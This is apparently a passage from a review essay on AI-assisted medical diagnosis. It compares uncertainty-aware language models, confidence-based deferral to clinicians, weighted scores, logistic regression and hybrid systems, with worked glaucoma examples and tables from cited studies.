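A model can also learn to identify when a patient does not meet the formal criteria for a diagnosis. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to do this and called the result ConfiDx. They took hospital notes that met the criteria for a disease and removed some of the evidence from half of them. The task was to name the most likely disease, judge whether the evidence was sufficient and explain both answers.

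Before training, the best of the four models scored 5.7% on recognising uncertainty. Guessing would get half of the notes right, so the models probably flagged almost none of the incomplete ones. After training, the scores ranged from 59% to 66%. They were lower on diseases the models had not seen in training (47% on average) and on notes from another hospital system (50%), but still far above the scores before training.

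Zhou and colleagues also tested commercial models on 20 published case reports, giving them the correct diagnosis and its criteria. The models correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of the reports, compared with at least 80% for ConfiDx. With only 20 reports, the difference is a few cases. In a separate test on 200 notes, clinicians working alone did better than ConfiDx alone. Using ConfiDx improved the clinicians' recognition of uncertainty by 10.7% but did not noticeably improve their diagnoses.

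A diagnosis can still be the best answer when one of its criteria is unmet. Experts checked that removing the evidence had not changed the diagnosis, so the original disease was still the best answer for every incomplete note. A doctor might reasonably act on some of those diagnoses. ConfiDx allows for this by giving both the likely disease and the warning, which the glaucoma study's yes/no format could not do.

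*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system that uses probabilities to choose which cases to hand over to a clinician. At each step, its model returns a probability for every option instead of writing text. Its accuracy averaged 86.5% over five runs on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. In one of those runs, it kept the cases in which its confidence was at least 70% and sent the rest to a clinician.

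| Decision2Care's diagnosis | Kept | Sent to a clinician | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 265 | 210 | 475 |
| Wrong | 4 | 67 | 71 |
| Total | 269 | 277 | 546 |

The system sent 67 of its 71 wrong diagnoses to a clinician for review, along with 210 correct ones. Of the diagnoses it kept, 98.5% were correct. Its confidence in each diagnosis it sent for review was below 70%, but 76% of them were correct, so its confidence in these cases was too low. Bao and colleagues had chosen the threshold to keep about half of the cases, without weighing the burden of a review against the harm of an error.

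Chow's costs can be used to estimate roughly when this policy is worthwhile. If an error counts as 1 and a review as *c*, acting on every diagnosis totals 71, while sending 277 cases to a clinician who corrects every error totals 4 + 277*c*, which is lower only if *c* is below about 0.24. But clinicians also make mistakes. Four physicians who worked up 290 admissions from the set that supplied most of these cases were right in 77.6%, about the same as Decision2Care's 76% on the cases it sent for review. Deferring helps only if the clinician does better than the system on those patients, for example by examining them or by using the system's list of possible diagnoses.

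The system appropriately withheld most diagnoses when the evidence was poor. When Bao and colleagues removed the patients' histories, overall accuracy fell to 59.4%, but the system kept its diagnosis in only 35% of cases, and 97.5% of those diagnoses were right. They then replaced the most important results with normal findings. Accuracy fell to 22.2%, and the system kept its diagnosis in just 4.2% of cases, of which 84.3% were right. Normal results that conflicted with the rest of the evidence led the system to withhold diagnoses, much as Wang and colleagues described in GPT-4o, and here this prevented hundreds of errors.

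### Needless tests and delay

The main objection to withholding a diagnosis is that it leads to unnecessary tests and delays treatment that patients need. Pauker and Kassirer's model identifies some of these unnecessary tests. Suppose a patient has a 95% probability of glaucoma, the figure calculated earlier for a normal cup-to-disc ratio and three abnormal findings. A normal result on the illustrative visual field test would lower the probability only to 81%. The doctor would still treat, so using the test to decide whether to treat adds only expense and delay. The test might still be useful for measuring how far the disease has progressed.

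Glaucoma guidelines contain several rules that limit unnecessary care. NICE tells clinicians not to refer people solely because of a pressure reading from a device that doesn't touch the eye, and to consider repeating an abnormal pressure or visual field test before they refer. According to Kozimor and colleagues' summary, the European guidelines generally describe check-ups more than once a year as poor value for money for people who have raised eye pressure but no glaucoma. A model that recommended further tests whenever a diagnosis was uncertain would work against these rules.

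There is less direct evidence against cautious models. Qwen's 43 lost diagnoses and the 210 correct ones that Decision2Care sent for review show that caution can create a lot of extra work. But Qwen's patients were synthetic and Decision2Care used old hospital records, so neither experiment could measure whether the delay or an extra test would have harmed anyone. Yang and Wu mention delayed care and a heavier workload for clinicians only as possible risks.

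The harm from delaying a diagnosis would also depend heavily on the disease. Chronic glaucoma usually develops over years, so a patient can often wait some weeks for a visual field test. A large blood clot in the lung can kill within hours, so repeatedly delaying the diagnosis to get one more result could do far more harm.

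## Whether a weighted score or a trained classifier decides better

Having a formula or a trained classifier make the decision instead of the LLM might prevent some missed diagnoses. In the glaucoma study, the weighted score found 25 of the 40 sick patients when the cup-to-disc ratio was missing, while GPT-4o found 5.

A formula counts every indicator and weighs it the same way for each patient. Strong abnormal findings can outweigh a normal one, and a clinic that misses too many patients can lower the threshold. But a formula with a high threshold or a careless rule for missing findings will also leave sick patients undiagnosed.

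### Formulas against expert judgement

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest comparison they knew of between a formula and human judgement, a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners on parole. For each prisoner, the sociologist Burgess counted the favourable and unfavourable factors among 21, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

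Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one study, which favoured the experts only because of a statistical error.

A later, much larger review covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. In Grove and Meehl's summary of it, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the experts. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies. The full review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

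The review left out comparisons in which experts could "reserve judgment" but the formula had to give an answer for every case, because the experts could have skipped the hardest ones. It therefore shows that formulas tend to do better when both must answer, but not whether experts withhold answers in the right cases.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did.

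A weighted score can work without very good weights. Dawes calls a weighted sum "improper" if nobody has fitted its weights to past outcomes. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of his examples. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. The random weights all had the right sign, so a favourable finding never lowered the score.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
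|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only in the first row, the only study of diagnosis. That study had 861 patients for 11 test scores, or 78 per score, while the studies of grades had 90 students for 10 variables, or nine per variable. Dawes says fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per variable to beat equal ones. Four eye indicators would then require 60 to 80 patients, but if 10% had glaucoma, only six to eight would have the disease, which is probably too few.

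These results help explain how the weights in the glaucoma study could work well even though they ranked the rim above atrophy. They explain less about GPT-4o's strictness, because a correlation measures only how well a judge ranks people.

### One patient, with and without the key finding

Suppose the cup-to-disc ratio has a weight of 0.4, atrophy 0.3, the rim 0.2 and haemorrhage 0.1, and the decider answers "sick" at a score of 0.5 or more. A patient with a normal rim and three abnormal findings scores

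0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8,

so the answer is "sick". The normal rim costs the patient 0.2 points and can't block the diagnosis by itself.

A second patient has an abnormal rim, atrophy and no haemorrhage, and nobody has measured the cup-to-disc ratio. The score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which just reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 0.6, the formula would withhold the diagnosis too. The three remaining weights add up to exactly 0.6, so the formula would become an all-must-agree rule that requires every available finding to be abnormal.

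This happens because a missing finding adds nothing to the score, just like a normal one. There are several ways to avoid it:

| Treatment of the missing ratio | Score | Answer at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---:|---|
| Count it as normal | 0.50 | "Healthy" |
| Rescale the other weights to add up to 1 | 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83 | "Sick" |
| Count it as half abnormal | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70 | "Sick" |
| Compute the range of possible scores | 0.50 to 0.90 | "Cannot tell" |

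Rescaling assumes that the missing finding would have resembled the others, which becomes risky when few findings are left. If haemorrhage is the only indicator checked and it is abnormal, the rescaled score is 1, even though haemorrhage is a weak sign of glaucoma.

If a missing finding counts as half abnormal, a person nobody has examined scores 0.5, which is enough for "sick" at the original threshold. Half is also the wrong value for many patients. If the findings are independent, the likelihood ratios calculated earlier imply about a 63% chance that the second patient's cup-to-disc ratio is abnormal, but only about 5% for someone whose other three findings are normal. Using an estimate for each patient would be better, but that requires data from past patients.

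Reporting a range of possible scores avoids guessing the missing value. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) used such ranges to check a language model's diagnoses of fictional patients against the Alvarado score, which adds up points for eight signs of appendicitis. A keyword search extracted the signs from each case. In one case, the model had diagnosed too confidently on too little evidence. The possible scores ran from 3 to 8, which did not support a definite diagnosis. Another patient had no neutrophil count (a blood test), but the possible scores ran from 7 to 9, and even the lowest meant high risk.

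Calculating the range of possible scores shows whether the missing items could change the decision, which the other remedies can't do. But a range treats unlikely values the same as likely ones. If several items are missing, most ranges will cross the threshold and the formula will rarely give a result. Yin's few invented cases can't show how often that would happen in a clinic.

### Weights learned from past cases

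Wang and colleagues did not fit any weights to past patients. *Logistic regression*, one of the simplest trained classifiers, does this with a weighted sum that gives the log odds of disease:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + Σᵢ *bᵢxᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 for an abnormal finding and 0 for a normal one. Training chooses the values of *b* that make the recorded diagnoses most probable. If the findings are independent, each *bᵢ* is log(LR⁺/LR⁻), where LR⁺ is the likelihood ratio for an abnormal finding and LR⁻ is the one for a normal finding. The figures from the glaucoma study give a *bᵢ* of 3.9 for the cup-to-disc ratio, 1.8 for the rim, 5.7 for atrophy and 1.4 for haemorrhage.

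These weights are about 0.30, 0.14, 0.44 and 0.11 when scaled to add up to 1. The language model had chosen 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so it gave the rim about twice the weight the data support and gave atrophy less than half the weight they support. If 10% of patients have glaucoma, a score of 0.46 on the new scale corresponds to a 50% probability of the disease. A real fit would differ somewhat, because the ratio and the rim are related, and it would need testing on other photographs.

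*Boosted trees* are more flexible. They consist of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so they can learn that a finding matters more in combination with another. The gain is often modest. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) reviews studies in which logistic regression typically scores 0.78 to 0.80 and boosted trees 0.83 to 0.87. The studies covered different diseases and used different measures, so the type of classifier may not explain the whole difference.

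Classifiers also differ in how they treat missing values. Logistic regression needs a number for every input, so someone has to fill the gap with an average or with an estimate based on the patient's other findings. An extra input can record that the value was missing. Boosted-tree programs can usually accept the gap. At each branching point, they learn from the training cases which branch patients without that value should follow.

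Both methods need training cases with missing findings. If every training case includes a cup-to-disc ratio, the classifier can't learn how to decide without one. Designers can delete some values during training or fit a separate classifier for each set of available findings. With four indicators, the second approach requires 15 classifiers.

A missing test result can also be informative, since doctors tend to order a test when they suspect something. A classifier may then learn that patients without the test are usually healthy. It would make mistakes at a hospital where the test is missing because the machine is broken.

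### Trained classifiers that rarely answer "sick"

Fitting the weights does not prevent missed diagnoses. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) trained logistic regression on 1,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and varied the proportion who were sick. The test group always had 1,500 sick and 1,500 healthy people.

| Sick to healthy in training | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) |
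|---|---:|---:|
| 50:1 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 1:1 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| 1:10 | 3.4 | 99.1 |
| 1:50 | 0.7 | 99.7 |

When trained on one sick person for every 50 healthy ones, the classifier found 10 of the 1,500 sick people in the test, a more extreme case of withholding than any in the glaucoma study. Yet discrimination *d′* falls only from 0.60 in the 1:1 row to 0.55 in the 1:10 row. The classifier still separates the two groups about as well, but its threshold is in the wrong place for the test group.

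This is easy to fix because the classifier gives a probability. It learned from a group in which one person in 11 was sick, so lowering the threshold from 50% to about 9% would roughly correct for a test group that is half sick. A clinic where one patient in 11 is sick would not need this correction.

Neural networks can have the same fault. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* reports that, on two large health surveys, some networks ranked people about as well as other classifiers did, but their balanced accuracy fell sharply once a threshold turned the rankings into answers.

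### Language models against trained classifiers

When the inputs are measurements and past cases are plentiful, trained classifiers usually beat language models. *ClinicRealm* compares the two at predicting deaths and hospital readmissions from structured records. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, with no training on the task, generally did worse than classifiers trained on the full data. When the classifiers had only a few training examples, the best language models were highly competitive on the more complex of the two datasets.

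*LungDiag* presents a trained system for diagnosing respiratory disease and compares it with ChatGPT 4.0 and nine specialists on 110 patient records. The system's F1 for the most likely disease was 0.745, against 0.440 for ChatGPT and 0.541 for the best physician. When each could name three diseases, the gap narrowed, with LungDiag at 0.927 and ChatGPT at 0.771. ChatGPT therefore often listed the right disease but did not rank it first.

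Smaller comparisons are hard to interpret. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), logistic regression detected heart disease with a recall of 85.7% and an F1 of 85.0%. But the language models judged only 30 patients, so a different answer on one patient can change their accuracy by over three percentage points.

In *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) turned the measurements of 660 hospital patients into text and asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B about sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), irregular heartbeat and heart failure. The probability that each model gave to the answer "Yes" always lay between 32.3% and 33.7%, so a threshold of 50% would have diagnosed no one and a threshold of 30% would have diagnosed everyone.

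Placing the threshold inside that narrow band would not have helped either, because the probabilities ranked patients no better than chance (average AUC 49.9 out of 100). Gao and colleagues then trained boosted trees on the models' internal representations of the same text. For sepsis, these did almost as well as boosted trees trained on the raw measurements, so the representations contained useful information that the models' answers did not reflect. This fits the view that models combine findings badly, though the evidence comes from two models that are now several generations old.

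### A language model that beat voting

Some results favour the LLM decider. In *ADAgent*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system for Alzheimer's disease in which several trained models examine brain scans and GPT-4o combines their predictions. They compared GPT-4o with two fixed rules, averaging the models' probabilities and taking a majority vote. One task was to predict which people with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's within three years.

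| Aggregator | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 27.3 | 93.1 | 35.5 | 77.0 |
| Majority vote | 21.2 | 94.1 | 30.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 94.1 | 56.1 | 82.2 |

In this test, it was the fixed rules that withheld diagnoses. Four of the five trained models identified under 40% of the people who developed the disease. A majority vote needs at least three models to agree, whereas GPT-4o could accept a minority prediction.

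The table's recall for GPT-4o is probably too high. The other rows, and those for the five models alone, all fit a test group of 45 people, 11 of whom developed Alzheimer's. In that group, a recall of 54.5% and a specificity of 94.1% would give an accuracy of 84.4% and an F1 of about 63%, not the published 82.2% and 56.1%. A recall of about 45% would fit both published figures. That is still far better than voting, but it means identifying five of the 11 people instead of two or three.

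The best of the five models, CMViM, did about as well alone, with a recall of 51.5% and an F1 of 57.5%. GPT-4o may have gained its advantage largely by following CMViM's output. A weighted vote fitted to past cases could also have favored CMViM, and a lower threshold for the average might also have raised recall. Hou and colleagues tested neither, so their result shows only that GPT-4o beat two crude rules and leaves open whether it would beat a good one.

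GPT-4o's advantage was also small when one type of scan was missing. With only MRI scans, it was right in 54.3% of cases and the majority vote in 53.6%, and the vote had slightly higher recall. With only PET scans, the paper's table comparing aggregators lists GPT-4o's accuracy as 64.4%, but that whole row repeats its results with both scans. Another table gives 59.4%, compared with 58.2% for both fixed rules. The system also switched to models designed for the remaining scan, so GPT-4o never had to work from a fixed list of findings with some missing.

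Better inputs can also make an LLM that makes the diagnosis much less likely to miss disease. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* tested ten models on brain MRI reports. DeepSeek-R1's recall rose from 72.7% to 89.6% when it received structured findings and clinical information instead of free text alone. Its specificity also rose, from 98.2% to 99.2%, so it found more disease without raising more false alarms. The other nine models showed the same trend.

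### What a formula leaves out

A formula can use only the findings on its list. Meehl's 1954 book gives the well-known example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. An eye patient might likewise have an injury or a tumour that explains a damaged optic nerve, and a score based on four glaucoma indicators could not take that into account.

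Experts who freely overrule a formula lose its advantage, because they tend to see too many exceptions. But a person can still add something. When physicians in *LungDiag* used the trained system, their F1 for the most likely disease rose to 0.834, compared with 0.745 for the system alone. They presumably corrected some of its mistakes using details it had missed or misjudged.

Free text holds many of those details. *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* tested boosted trees that predict which tests doctors will order. Adding the written notes to the structured data raised recall from 68.4% to 75.4% and F1 from 0.721 to 0.784. The notes alone were more useful than the structured data alone. A diagnostic formula that ignores the notes may lose information in a similar way, although the paper tested predictions of test orders rather than diagnoses.

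New diseases are a problem for trained classifiers because there are no past cases to learn from. Experts can still build a fixed score if they already know which signs matter, and a language model can at least apply general medical knowledge. The results in *ClinicRealm* with few training examples suggest that language models are most useful in this situation.

A classifier's weights can also become inaccurate when it moves to another clinic. The patient with an abnormal cup-to-disc ratio, a haemorrhage and a normal rim had a 59% probability of glaucoma in a group where 10% had the disease. In a group where 4% have it, the same findings give a probability of only 35%. If nothing else differs, changing *b*₀ alone corrects a logistic regression. A different camera or a less accurate segmentation model would change the findings themselves, so the clinic would need new weights.

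### Letting the model read and a rule decide

The weighted score in the glaucoma study was a hybrid in which language models described the atrophy and haemorrhage and a formula made the decision. GPT-4o is good at this kind of reading. In *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, it read radiologists' summaries and identified every patient with a blood clot in the lung, with a specificity of 94.6%. A trained text classifier raised no false alarms but missed a third of the clots, and its F1 was 0.800, against 0.975 for GPT-4o. Although GPT-4o missed many glaucoma cases, it evidently can give a positive diagnosis when a doctor has already written down the finding.

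However, models sometimes misread findings, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of findings. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of breast cancer patients. In one family of models, accuracy ranged from 50.4% for the smallest to 94.8% for the largest. If a formula needs four findings and the errors are independent, even a model with 94.8% accuracy gets all four right for only 81% of patients. One error can make the formula miss a diagnosis. If the model records the first patient's cup-to-disc ratio as normal, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the formula outputs "healthy".

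The model can also choose the formula. In *RiskAgent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick one of 387 medical calculators, extract the inputs from the question and report the calculator's result. It correctly answered 78.3% of questions about risk categories and 76.3% of questions about numerical risks, compared with 50.7% and 38.4% for GPT-4o without the calculators. But the researchers had used the same calculators to produce the correct answers, so the test shows only that a model with a calculator reproduces the calculator's results more often. It doesn't show whether the model better predicts what happens to patients.

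With access to calculators, models still had difficulty choosing one and reading the inputs. On a separate set of calculation problems, calculators raised GPT-4o's accuracy on risk scores only from 32.5% to 52.9%. A hybrid also has to use the formula to determine the diagnosis. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* gave models an assessment scale but left the diagnosis to them. GPT-4o's recall was 22.9% without the scale and 22.3% with it.

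The roles can also be reversed, with trained classifiers making the easy decisions and a language model deciding when they disagree. *CARE-Agent*, by Zhan, Cai and colleagues, uses two classifiers to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit. If only one classifier gives a diagnosis a probability of at least 50%, a language model reads the patient's history and answers yes or no. The system then averages the two probabilities with that answer, counted as 1 or 0.

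This gives the language model a lot of influence. A disputed diagnosis that the two classifiers rate at 60% and 40% gets a final score of 0.67 if the language model accepts it. A diagnosis that both classifiers rate at 90% gets only 0.60, because the language model doesn't vote on it and the system still divides by three.

The method nevertheless did better than averaging the two classifiers. On two sets of hospital records, the share of correct diagnoses among its top ten predictions was 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher. The system also took about 90% less time than a language model used alone, because the language model handled only disagreements between the classifiers. Zhan and colleagues did not try a third trained classifier as the tie-breaker, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a language model.
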